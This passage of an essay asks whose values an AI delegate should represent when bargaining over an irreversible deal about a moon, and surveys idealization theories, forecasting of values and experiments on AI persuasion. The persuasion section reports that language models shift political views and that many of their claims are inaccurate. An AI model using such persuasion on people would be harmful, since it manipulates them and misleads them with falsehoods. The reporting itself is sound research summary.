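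Jefferson is harsher towards the counterparty. He imagines that Louis XV's generation borrows money in Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years, and promises 12⅝% a year forever after that. The borrowers spend it all on food and drink. Jefferson says that the next generation owes nothing, because it would be paying for what others consumed. Yet the lenders aren't cheating anyone, and their terms are quite ordinary. At 5% compound interest, roughly the rate in another of his examples, 19 years without payment would multiply the debt by about 2.5, and 5% of that larger debt is about 12⅝% of the original loan.

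This example doesn't fit B well, because B's later members still have the nearby projects. Jefferson would probably not be swayed by that difference. He describes people who bought perpetual privileges in good faith as buyers of something the seller had no right to sell, and he calls compensating them a matter of generosity. But the same principle should mean that A's present members couldn't give away their successors' veto, just as B's couldn't give away their successors' freedom to settle the moon. Cancelling the deal should therefore return the veto to A for any new project. The existing buildings would remain, so B would still gain from the deal unless it paid for what it kept.

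### Deals that expire or need renewing

The dead-hand position allows long-term cooperation. Jefferson wanted France to declare in its new constitution that any debt still unpaid after 19 years would be void. Lenders would then know the limit in advance and adjust their terms. If A had known that B's promise would lapse in year 19, it could have demanded more at the start, perhaps a large payment from what B's present members already owned.

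The communities could also exchange temporary promises. For 19 years, A would suspend its veto and B would leave 60% of the moon alone. Both memberships at the time would have to agree to each renewal. Paine recommended something similar for peace treaties, which he thought would last longer if nations renewed them every seven or ten years. People who disliked the terms could wait for the next negotiation, so they would have less reason to fight.

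Renewal works only if both sides still have something to offer. The temporary version improves on the original deal in this respect, because A could withhold permission for further building. But A wants the moon left untouched for good, and a series of 19-year promises can only postpone settlement. If B declines a single renewal and builds, no later agreement can make the moon untouched again.

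## Bargaining for what members would want after reflection

Madison and Jefferson argued about which generation's wishes should count, but people of any generation can be wrong about what they want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. If A's 600 members are similarly mistaken about the moon, a delegate that bargains for exactly what they ask for could leave them with the mistake permanently.

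The third position is that the delegate should serve A's idealized members, meaning the members as they would be if they were better informed and had reflected carefully. It draws on ideal-advisor accounts of value, which hold that what is good for someone depends on what an improved version of that person would want for them.

### What an ideal advisor would tell the delegate

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a well-known version of this idea. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) states it as the view that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The wording matters because my fully informed self's needs may differ from mine. That self would have no use for a map, for example, but would want me to want one.

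In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith gives a similar account of reasons for action. He holds that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do in their actual circumstances if they were fully rational. He also thinks that fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances, whereas Railton's account allows what is good to differ from person to person.

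On Railton's account, A's delegate would model each member separately. If many of them want the moon left alone because they believe it has microbes, and surveys show it is sterile, the delegate should bargain less hard to protect it. The delegate would still need a rule for combining 600 answers, which an account of one person's good doesn't supply. On Smith's account, the delegate should expect all members to reach the same answer, and disagreement would suggest it hadn't finished idealizing. B's members should reach that answer too, so the two communities might have no moral disagreement left to trade over.

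Such accounts appeal partly because they make a person's good depend on something in that person, as Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. The delegate isn't supposed to replace A's values with better ones from outside. Shemmer adds a limit that would help keep the delegate honest. What my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. By the same reasoning, a delegate shouldn't pursue terms for A that it could never explain to A's actual members.

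### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for building idealization into an AI system is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward as an initial goal for a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with Fred, who asks for one of two boxes because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in the other box, so giving Fred the box he asked for doesn't help him. Yudkowsky extends this distinction between what someone asks for and what they want to all of humanity, considering what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

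He describes three things that can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability in where a person's reflection would lead. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if given one but complain if not given one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

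Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much more agreement before doing something than before preventing something. If our distant future selves would probably greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Within two days he had second thoughts about putting these rules in the initial design, because they might make its mistakes too hard to correct.

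Under the original rules, A's delegate would need very broad agreement among idealized members before giving up the veto, which A can't get back once B has built. It would need less agreement to ask for the moon's protection, because protection is preventive. The delegate would therefore be readier to demand the protection than to give up the veto for it, which helps little if B will accept only the veto in return.

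The delegate would also have to decide which people reflect together. A's members might become more certain of their founding value if they reflect only with one another, and less certain if B's members join the discussion. Yudkowsky includes everyone, partly so that no group has a motive to fight over the starting point. A delegate that works for A alone and leaves B out can't appeal to that reason.

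### Fewer regrets later

The best reason to bargain for idealized members is that thoughtful later members are unlikely to regret a deal that survives careful reflection. If A's members would eventually see that an empty moon doesn't matter, it is much better for the delegate to discover this in year 0, while A still has its veto. This reason is stronger the longer people live, because more of the drift would then come from members' own thinking, which the delegate could have anticipated.

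Idealization also helps with the case of Parfit's Russian, who signs away his land as a young socialist and wants it back in middle age. A delegate serving his idealized self would ask what he would conclude if he thought the matter through with all the facts. If he would remain a socialist, his older self has merely lost his ideals and the gift should stand. But if he would come to share his older self's view, he shouldn't have signed.

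However, bargaining this way protects later members only from regrets that come from thinking carefully. B's campaigners may persuade some of A's members with bad arguments, and newcomers may arrive with values that the original 600 would not have reached however long they reflected. Both groups could regret a deal that an idealized A would have approved.

The present members may also reject what the delegate says they would want after reflection. Yudkowsky warns against believing a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. In everyday life, he thinks, people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. He allows that a superintelligent AI may need different precautions. But A's delegate signs agreements for 600 people and can ask them what they want, so the politician is a fairly close comparison.

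### Lives known only from inside

To compare two ways of life with full information, a person must know what each is like to live, as well as the facts about it. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) questions the common thought that we could evaluate our options if we knew enough about all of them at once, because she doubts that one person could take in all this information. How a life feels depends on the character and outlook of the person living it, and the outlook that makes one life intelligible may make another impossible to appreciate.

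Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. If the advisor lives through each possible life in turn, memories of the earlier lives will change how the later ones feel. If the advisor instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, there is little reason to expect the advisor to be a calm and reliable judge. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further point that the limits idealization removes help shape our ability to value things as we do.

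For example, A's members might live in a culture that has always seen an empty moon and never imagined it inhabited, or they might be born in a settlement there. Nobody who remembers life in the settlement can experience that culture as its own people do.

This objection was aimed at accounts of what makes a person's own life go well. It has less force if A's members value the moon for its own sake, because they wouldn't have to live through anything to learn that the moon is sterile. But if their attachment is closer to reverence, it may depend on nobody ever having been there, and an advisor who knows what settlement is like may be unable to share it.

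### When the procedure decides the deal

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) is sympathetic to idealization but doubts that it can give people a single authoritative standard. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If an altruist learns that it would do the same to her, it is unclear whether her idealized self should read it. Afterwards she would say that it had shown her something true, but beforehand she may regard it as brainwashing. The order in which people read books or have experiences could also change the values they end up with, even if they all eventually have the same books and experiences behind them.

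Suppose A's delegate has two reasonable procedures for working out what members would want after reflection. In the first, members study all the relevant facts and reflect alone, giving considerable weight to their existing convictions. Afterwards 70%, or 420 people, still want the moon untouched. In the second, members argue with people of many different views and give more weight to consistency. Afterwards only 30%, or 180 people, still want it untouched.

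Suppose keeping the veto is worth 50 to every member, and protecting 60% of the moon is worth 100 to those who still hold the founding value and nothing to the rest. The choice of procedure then changes what the delegate should do, even though the members and the facts are the same. Under the first procedure, the protection is worth an average of 70 per member, so the delegate should sign. Under the second, the average is 30, so the delegate should keep the veto.

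Averaging the two procedures doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the weights. If the first procedure gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the protection is worth 30 + 40w, which is more than 50 only if w is above one half. The delegate could instead refuse to give up anything irreversible unless, say, three-quarters of members supported it under both procedures. A would then keep its veto, even if all 600 actual members wanted the deal.

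Carlsmith considers three ways to justify a procedure, and finds problems with each. The first is to find a procedure that is best whatever anyone thinks of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, but facts alone don't determine how much weight to give simplicity or intuition. The second is to use the procedure people actually favour, but they may be divided about that too, and some may choose one that shields their beliefs from challenge. The third is to use the procedure they would favour after idealization, which is circular. It is also too easy to satisfy, since people whose values a procedure has changed will often approve of it, and even a brainwashed person may feel enlightened.

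Carlsmith allows that different idealization procedures may still agree on a good deal. For example, none of his plausible idealized selves would want to devote his resources to eating bricks. A's delegate could use idealization more modestly, to reject terms that members would regret under almost any reasonable procedure. It could also show members the 70% and 30% results and let them decide what to make of the difference. This fits Carlsmith's view that people have to choose how far to defer to their hypothetical selves.

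### Whether reflection would bring people together

The choice of procedure would matter much less if all the procedures led to the same conclusions. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether, even under fairly good conditions, most people would come to share an accurate moral view and be motivated to act on it. They grant that much moral disagreement comes from factual disagreements or errors in reasoning, which advanced AI could help correct. A person might eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years.

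They still don't expect this kind of convergence. People today agree on goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal, and partly because of social pressure to conform. People also haven't reflected very much so far. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then argue that the prospects are doubtful whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, people may well converge on true beliefs, but the truth could be so alien that they don't want to act on it, or even to learn it. If there aren't, people have to choose how to reflect as well as what to value, and nothing guarantees that different choices lead to the same result. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, and still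 disagree about which experiences are best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future. A's delegate needs a less demanding kind of agreement. It needs 600 people who already share a value to agree on one question, and they may well do so. But the walking comparison suggests that a common starting point isn't much reassurance if the reflection is long. Even members who still want the moon "untouched" may come to disagree about whether they care about its landscape or its silence, and those two concerns could call for different terms.

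People may also not care what their idealized selves think. Forethought gives the example of buying a partner a birthday present. You may suspect you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger after countless years of ethical reflection, but you would probably buy the present anyway. If A's members feel this way about the moon, the delegate could bind them to terms designed for idealized selves they will never become.

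### What B can check

B has a different problem, because it can't check what A's idealized members would accept. A's delegate might announce that they would never take less than 80% of the moon. B can poll A's actual members, and it can compare a forecast of their later views with what they turn out to think, but it can't consult the idealized members because they don't exist. The delegate also has a motive to report whichever method of idealizing its members produces the toughest demands. B's delegate could do the same, and each side would then be bargaining for hypothetical people whose supposed demands the other had no reason to believe.

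The communities could agree to use the same model and procedure, but negotiating over the procedure would be much like negotiating over the deal itself, because in the example above the procedure determines whether A should sign at all. It seems better for A to use idealization privately, as advice about which offers to accept. B then only needs to know that A's actual members have authorized the terms.

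### A mistake at signing or a later regret

The voiding clause in Forethought's essay on early deals relies less on hypothetical people, because the future AI model would judge only whether the deal was ill-conceived when the parties made it. Courts can already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, but poor judgement alone usually isn't enough. Forethought thinks rapid intellectual progress and AI help for judges could make broader protection workable. It cites the vouchers for shares of national wealth that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about equity markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums.

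Such a clause has to separate a bad decision from a bad outcome. Suppose B expects the nearby projects to be worth 100. The evidence in year 0 gives a 20% chance that settling the protected part of the moon would be worth 300 and an 80% chance that it would be worth 10. B's expected loss is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 10 = 68, which is less than 100, so the deal is good. If settlement turns out to be worth 300, B will regret signing, but it made no mistake and the deal should stand. If the evidence in year 0 actually supported a 50% chance of 300, the expected loss was 155, which is more than 100. In that case B misjudged the terms, and the model could void the deal.

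The clause still wouldn't release B merely because its members had come to see settlement as a duty. B would need a review or exit clause for that. This limit makes the clause fairer to A than letting B leave whenever it is unhappy, and both sides can examine the same records. They would still have to negotiate which model to use and exactly what to ask it. They should also decide what happens to the nearby buildings if the model's answer voids the deal after forty years.

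Moral mistakes are harder to handle. Suppose that by year 0 someone had published an argument that would have convinced most of A's members that empty moons don't matter, but few of them had read it. If the model counts this as a mistake, it has to decide which arguments they should have considered and what they would have concluded, so it again has to choose between procedures like the two above. A and B could limit the clause to errors of fact and calculation, but that would help A less, since its members are probably more likely to be wrong about why an empty moon matters than about what is on it.

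## Bargaining for the members a community is expected to have

The fourth position is that the delegate should bargain for the members A is expected to have, with whatever values they are forecast to hold. Some group of people will make up A in year 40, and they will live with whatever the delegate signed. Perhaps nobody, however, will ever hold the views that A's members would reach through careful reflection.

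The expected members don't have to be wiser than the present 600. If they are forecast to lose interest in the moon because a popular drama made settlement look glamorous, the delegate takes that as given.

### The people who will live under the deal

The view appeals mainly because the people who sign a long deal are often not the ones who bear its burdens. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) imagines a man called Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He can't reverse the decision if he opts in now. He would like to opt in, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he does opt in, his older self will go without money that his younger self gave away. A permanent deal over a moon could be even more lopsided, since the 600 will live under it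 for some decades and their successors for as long as it lasts.

Bargaining for projected members also partly answers the dead-hand objection. A's later members still haven't consented, but the delegate has at least tried to work out what they would want, which the English Parliament of 1688 did not do for its descendants.

Elected politicians already do something similar. Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) contrasts "promissory" representation, in which politicians make campaign promises and then keep or break them, with several other forms. In one of these, *anticipatory* representation, politicians focus on what they think constituents will reward at the next election, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. A senator who promised to oppose an airport might vote for it because she expects her voters to be glad of it in four years.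 Mansbridge argues that the usual test of accountability, whether politicians kept their word, doesn't fit this form, and that we should judge it largely by how well the whole political system deliberates.

But most of the senator's future voters already exist, and they can vote her out if she guessed wrong. A's projected members can't dismiss the delegate in year 0, and dismissing it in year 40 won't undo the settlement of a moon. The need for re-election also gives politicians strong incentives to seek short-term gains and neglect the long term, Mansbridge (2005) argues in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*.

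She has more hope for "gyroscopic" representatives. Voters choose these people for already wanting the right things, then largely leave them alone. She says such people often care about the long term for its own sake. A could choose a delegate this way, but its present members would make the choice, so the delegate would probably start with their values.

### Weighing present members against projected ones

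The delegate can serve more than one group. Pettigrew suggests that a person whose values change should make decisions as a collective of different selves. He came to the problem through his long indecision about adopting a child, since he knew parenthood might change his values.

His rule takes a weighted average. If U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ are the values that a person's past, present and future selves put on an outcome, its overall value is

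U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where the weights α lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected value on this combined scale.

Pettigrew averages the selves' values but uses only the present self's beliefs. He reasons that when one person decides for a group, the others can complain if she uses only her own values, but not if she uses her own best estimate of the facts, since everyone wants to get the facts right. A's delegate should therefore use the best evidence available in year 0 to predict what a deal will do, and combine the values of present and projected members to judge whether that is good.

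Suppose that B offers A compensation during the negotiations if A will drop its claim to the protected 60%. Present members value the claim at 10 and projected members value it at 2. Both groups value the compensation at 5. A delegate serving present members keeps the claim, and one serving projected members sells it. If present members get weight w and projected members get 1 − w, the claim is worth

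10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w.

The claim is worth more than 5 only if w is above 3/8. With equal weights, it is worth 6 and the delegate keeps it. If present members get a quarter of the weight, it is worth 4 and the delegate sells it.

There are several sensible ways to set w, and they can lead to different decisions. Weighting by headcount gives the 600 present members two-thirds of the weight and the 300 projected members one-third, so A keeps the claim. The delegate could instead weight by time. Suppose the old values last for the first 40 years and the new ones prevail from then on. Over a century, w is 0.4 and the claim is worth 5.2, which is just enough for A to keep it. Over two centuries, w is 0.2 and the claim is worth only 3.6, so A should sell. The decision switches from keeping to selling when the period considered exceeds about 107 years.

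For a permanent deal, weighting by time pushes w towards zero, so the delegate would serve later members almost exclusively. Those members will keep changing too, and the people of year 40 may disagree with the people of year 90. A delegate that aims to serve projected members would need some other basis for choosing which of them to serve.

The calculation also works only if both groups' values can be put on one scale. Pettigrew notes that some philosophers deny this is possible even for different selves of the same person. Here the compensation provides a common measure because both groups happen to value it at 5. If projected members valued it at 8, A should keep the claim only when w is above 6/11, so equal weights would now favour selling.

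Averaging can even lead a group to reject a plan that everyone likes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which could be a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would value the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and she is 75% confident that it is the biopic. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% confident that it is the drama. Each expects to get 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, more than the 0 from staying home. But the average of their values is −1 whichever film it is, so under the averaging rule they would stay home.

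Pettigrew concedes that his rule has this kind of problem, though he thinks he can deal with it. He also regards such agreement as superficial, which seems right for A. Present members might welcome a deal because they expect B never to reach the moon, and projected members because they expect B to settle it quickly. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a weak reason to sign.

### Experiments in speaking for future people

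Some experiments have tested whether giving future people a spokesperson changes what a group decides. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) proposed that some living people play the part of an "imaginary future generation". In their game, each group of three stood for a generation and had ten minutes to discuss whether to choose a selfish option or a sustainable one. According to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, 60% of groups with a representative of future generations chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of groups without one.

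*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) reports an experiment on individuals. Each participant had a place in a queue of generations and faced 36 versions of a choice between a payoff of X, which imposed an irreversible cost of D on later generations, and a payoff of X − D, which imposed no cost on them. As the title indicates, people chose more sustainably when they first took a later generation's point of view.

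Hauser, Rand and colleagues tried a different remedy in *Cooperating with the Future* (2014). In their intergenerational goods game, five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than half in total, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise, later groups got nothing. When players decided individually, they almost always exhausted the pool, mostly because a minority took far too much. When they voted on how much everyone could take, the pool consistently survived, but only if the vote bound all of them.

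Nobody in that game represented the later players. Voting worked because it let a considerate majority restrain the others and reassured people who were willing to hold back if everyone else did. So a binding vote among A's 600 members might protect their successors quite well, even without a delegate who serves the members A is expected to have.

In all these games, later players wanted the same things as current ones, so a representative had to care about them but didn't have to predict their values. A's delegate has the harder task of speaking for people who may want something else. Current players in the games were also asked to take less so that later ones could have more. A spokesperson for A's projected members would be asking present members to sell something they treasure, and might have much less success.

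### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Suppose the delegate predicts that later members will value the claim at 2, and sells it. B settles the moon, and children in A grow up looking at its lights and never miss the dark. The forecast was correct. But if A had kept its claim, the same children might have grown up with songs and festivals about the empty moon, and valued the claim at 7. The forecast came true because the delegate acted on it. (A delegate could also change members' values by talking to them, much as recommender systems shape their users' future interests, an effect that Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*.)

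The delegate can avoid this mistake by making a separate forecast for each option. Pettigrew's framework allows this, because each possible future in it includes the values the person would hold there. If keeping the claim means later members will value it at 7, the claim is worth at least 7 whatever the weights, and A should refuse B's offer of 5.

But with separate forecasts, the delegate may favour whichever option produces people who are easier to please. Suppose that after a sale, later members grew so fond of the settled moon that they valued the outcome at 9. Selling is then worth 5w + 9(1 − w) and keeping is worth 10w + 7(1 − w), so the delegate should sell if w is below 2/7, even though much of the sale's score would come from values that the sale itself created.

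Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows why later approval can be a poor guide. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. It seems clear that she should wait, even though if she has the first child, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't prefer to have had the other. In a later article on nudges, which steer people towards a choice, Pettigrew discusses a similar worry, raised by Paul and Sunstein in 2019, that people may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values. If selling the claim is what makes A's later members glad of the sale, their gladness doesn't show that the delegate chose well.

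### Conceding before the decline

This approach may be riskier for a community that expects to shrink. If A's delegate bargained in year 0 as though A had only 300 members, it might accept 30% of the moon instead of 60%. A would then have given up half its share because of a decline that might never happen. B would also have a motive to pay for forecasts of A's decline. And if B's delegate served B's projected members, it would bargain for 700 people, so both delegates would move the terms in B's favour.

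This objection partly rests on confusing how many members A will have with what they will want. A's veto in year 0 is just as strong whatever happens later, and the delegate can use it to benefit future members. If the remaining 300 still love the empty moon, they will need the full 60% more than their predecessors did, because they will have less power to defend it by other means. A shrinking community may also lose its least committed members first. Those who stay could value the claim at 10 or more, and a delegate serving them should then negotiate harder.

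The objection is stronger when the forecast is that the remaining members will care less. Selling the claim for 5 would benefit them if they valued it at 2, but they could sell it themselves in year 40 if A still held it and B still wanted to buy. Waiting would let present members keep a claim they value at 10, and nobody would have to forecast the views of the members who later decided whether to sell. The delegate would therefore need a further reason to sell early, such as good evidence that B won't repeat its offer or that A's claim will become impossible to enforce.

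### Values that present members think corrupted

A's present members may see the forecast as a warning. Suppose the forecast is that later members will stop caring about the moon because B's campaigners will mislead them about it. A delegate serving projected members would then concede in year 0, before anyone had been misled, and B could get better terms merely because it was expected to deceive people.

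Present members don't have to reject every change, however. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. He would still like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and expects that spending time with her would have that effect. A's delegate could similarly give projected values full weight if present members would welcome or at least accept the change, and little weight otherwise. That would deal with B's lies. But if present members called every change corrupt, they would again be deciding everything for their successors.

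A narrower test would discount only changes that come from deception or pressure. The delegate would then have to forecast why members' values will change as well as how, which would be difficult. The test would also protect present members less than many would want. The landowner in Parfit's story would pass it because nobody tricked him into giving up his socialism, but his younger self would still be appalled.

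## How far a community's values can be forecast

A delegate that bargains for A's projected members has to predict how many people will belong to A in year 40 and what they will want. Sociologists and demographers who make such forecasts distinguish the effect of members changing their minds from the effect of new members replacing them, because replacement is much easier to predict.

### Changed minds and changed people

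Sociologists call a change in a population's values caused by births and deaths *cohort replacement*. A cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh's linear decomposition estimates how much of a change in values comes from replacement. It needs only repeated surveys, which can question different people each time.

The method pools the surveys and fits the equation

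V = α + β₁ × (survey year) + β₂ × (birth year),

where V is the view in question. The coefficient β₁ is the yearly change among people born in the same year, and β₂ is the difference between people born one year apart when both answer the same survey. Over any period, change within cohorts is β₁ times the years elapsed, and replacement is β₂ times the rise in the population's mean birth year.

Suppose surveys track the percentage of A's members who would accept a settled moon. The figure rises by 0.2 points a year within cohorts and by 0.5 points for each later year of birth. Over 20 years, A's mean birth year rises by only 16, because the average member is four years older at the end of the period. Change within cohorts contributes 0.2 × 20 = 4 points and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones contributes 0.5 × 16 = 8, for a total of 12. If this total isn't close to the change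 that the surveys recorded, a linear model fits the trend poorly.

The equation leaves out age, and adding it wouldn't help, because age is survey year minus birth year. Suppose growing a year older raises the figure by a, each passing year raises it by p for everyone, and being born a year later raises it by c. Then β₁ = p + a and β₂ = c − a, and many combinations of a, p and c fit the surveys equally well. The 0.2 points a year could come entirely from ageing, which will probably continue, or from a run of popular films about settlement, which may end.

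Generational replacement is easier to forecast, because most people who will be adults in ten years are already adults, and a delegate can ask them what they think. It also seems to matter more, since it appears to have been by far the strongest driver of change across 178 items in the US General Social Survey between 1975 and 2008.

Very long lives would take away this advantage. With hardly any deaths or newcomers, A's mean birth year might rise by only 2 years over the 20 years, and replacement would add 1 point instead of 8.

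### Whether adults change their minds for good

Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly, so unlike surveys that question different people each time, they can show whether someone who changes their mind keeps the new view. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) use panel studies to compare two accounts of how adults' views develop. In the *active updating* account, people revise their views when they meet new information, and the revisions last. In the *settled dispositions* account, early experience gives people a stable outlook, and their answers fluctuate around it.

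Three interviews are enough to distinguish updating from a settled outlook. Suppose a woman rates the importance of wild places at 4 out of 10 in one interview and 8 in the next. If she has updated, her second answer is the best guide to her third, so we should expect an 8. If her outlook is settled, both answers are equally good evidence of it, and we should expect something nearer 6. Let φ be the second answer's share of the weight in predicting the third. Pure updating means φ = 1, and a fully settled outlook means φ = 0.5.

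Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 attitudes and behaviours in General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014. They call the pattern complex, but somewhat more consistent with people having settled dispositions. Most of the change they saw between interviews did not last. Attitudes to homosexuality were among the exceptions, as many adults adopted a new view and kept it.

Such exceptions can ruin a forecast. If the yearly change within A's cohorts rose from 0.2 points to 1 point, the 20-year total would be 20 + 8 = 28 points instead of 12, and a forecaster who relied on replacement would miss more than half of the shift. It is hard to know beforehand which value will be the exception, but a value that two communities are openly bargaining over may be a likely candidate.

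The panels also follow each person for only about four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that the evidence for stability comes from short panels and conflicts with growing evidence from longer ones that people change after major life transitions. Its model, applied to six long-running panels, allows for both early imprinting and later change. A four-year panel will observe few people around the time they become a parent or lose a partner, but most of A's members will go through a transition of this kind in forty years.

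### Births, switching and the size of a community

Religious communities provide the best evidence on how membership changes, because demographers have counted them for a long time. Demographers typically project membership by applying birth and death rates to the ages of today's members. They assume that most children take their parents' religion, and they assume a rate of *switching*, which means leaving the religion of one's childhood for another or for none.

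The Pew Research Center, a US polling and demographic research organization, has made projections of this kind and since measured what happened. *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Muslim population grew fastest over that decade, while the Christian population grew more slowly than the world's. Pew estimated that Muslim women would have 2.9 children on average and other women 2.2, according to Middle East Eye. Muslims were also younger on average than members of any other major religion. Conversion contributed little to the change in their numbers worldwide.

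Births can therefore be a good guide only where few people switch communities. If two communities of equal size had those birth rates and every child stayed, the first would make up 57% of the next generation. If one in ten of the first community's children joined the other, its share would fall to 51%, removing most of the advantage from its higher birth rate.

The Wild Hunt's *New Reports Says Global Religion in Flux* notes that Pew revised its 2010 figures because it had newer data and better methods. An older projection may therefore miss Pew's 2020 count because it made a wrong assumption about births or religious switching, or simply because it started from a wrong figure. A fair test would rerun the old assumptions from the corrected 2010 figures.

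A is also far smaller than a world religion. Suppose each of its 600 members has an even chance of still belonging in year 40, and nobody joins. The expected number of members is then 300. If they all decide independently, the 95% range is roughly 275 to 325. But people tend to leave with their families and friends. If they stay or leave in blocks of 20, the range widens to roughly 190 to 410, so a forecast of 300 could be the best available and still be off by more than 100 people.

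### How far AI can move people

These methods assume that people will remain about as hard to persuade as they have been. That assumption still looked safe in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that conversations with OpenAI's voice model shifted Americans' party preferences 65% as much as conversations with a person did, and that almost none of the effect remained a week later.

Much larger experiments have since found stronger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average combination of model, training and instructions moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The team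 estimated that the most persuasive combination would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, and nearly 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate. B's campaigners could therefore be effective without knowing much about A's members, but they would need a model that can quickly produce many arguments about moons. Some of the claims in those arguments would probably be false.

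Human campaigners would struggle to match AI at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. Debaters who later practised against the AI did not significantly improve. The AI lost its lead only when the team limited it to human typing speed and message length.

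American voters seem harder to sway on candidates. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which over 2,300 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect on a real campaign is unclear.

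### How long the effects last

A forecast for year 40 depends much more on how much of a change in people's views lasts than on how far they move in the first ten minutes. The effects of single conversations fade substantially, even when the conversations are friendly. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that a five-minute chat with a bot playing a supporter of the other party made people warmer towards that party by 9.75 points. Like the political experiments, it included a later follow-up.

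| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | 1 week | about 21% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The figure for Lin and colleagues comes from a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The rows measure different things, so they don't form a single curve. The last row has the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the team went back to 2,782 people, most of whom had talked to their persuaders about ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The team had not preregistered this follow-up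 (published its plan in advance), so the result deserves a little more caution than the main ones.

This looks much like what Kiley and Vaisey found without any AI, that most people change their views and then change back. But 1.9 points is still a lot for one conversation, given that the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. In the example above, A's views drifted 12 points in 20 years, or 0.6 points a year, so 1.9 points equals about three years of ordinary drift.

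If the effects that remain from each conversation added up, six or seven conversations would match the whole 20-year change, but nobody knows whether they do. Later conversations may repeat arguments that people have already heard. Nobody argued the other side in the experiments, whereas A would presumably have persuasive AI of its own, unless the two communities agreed not to try to persuade each other's members.

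### Moral values and behaviour

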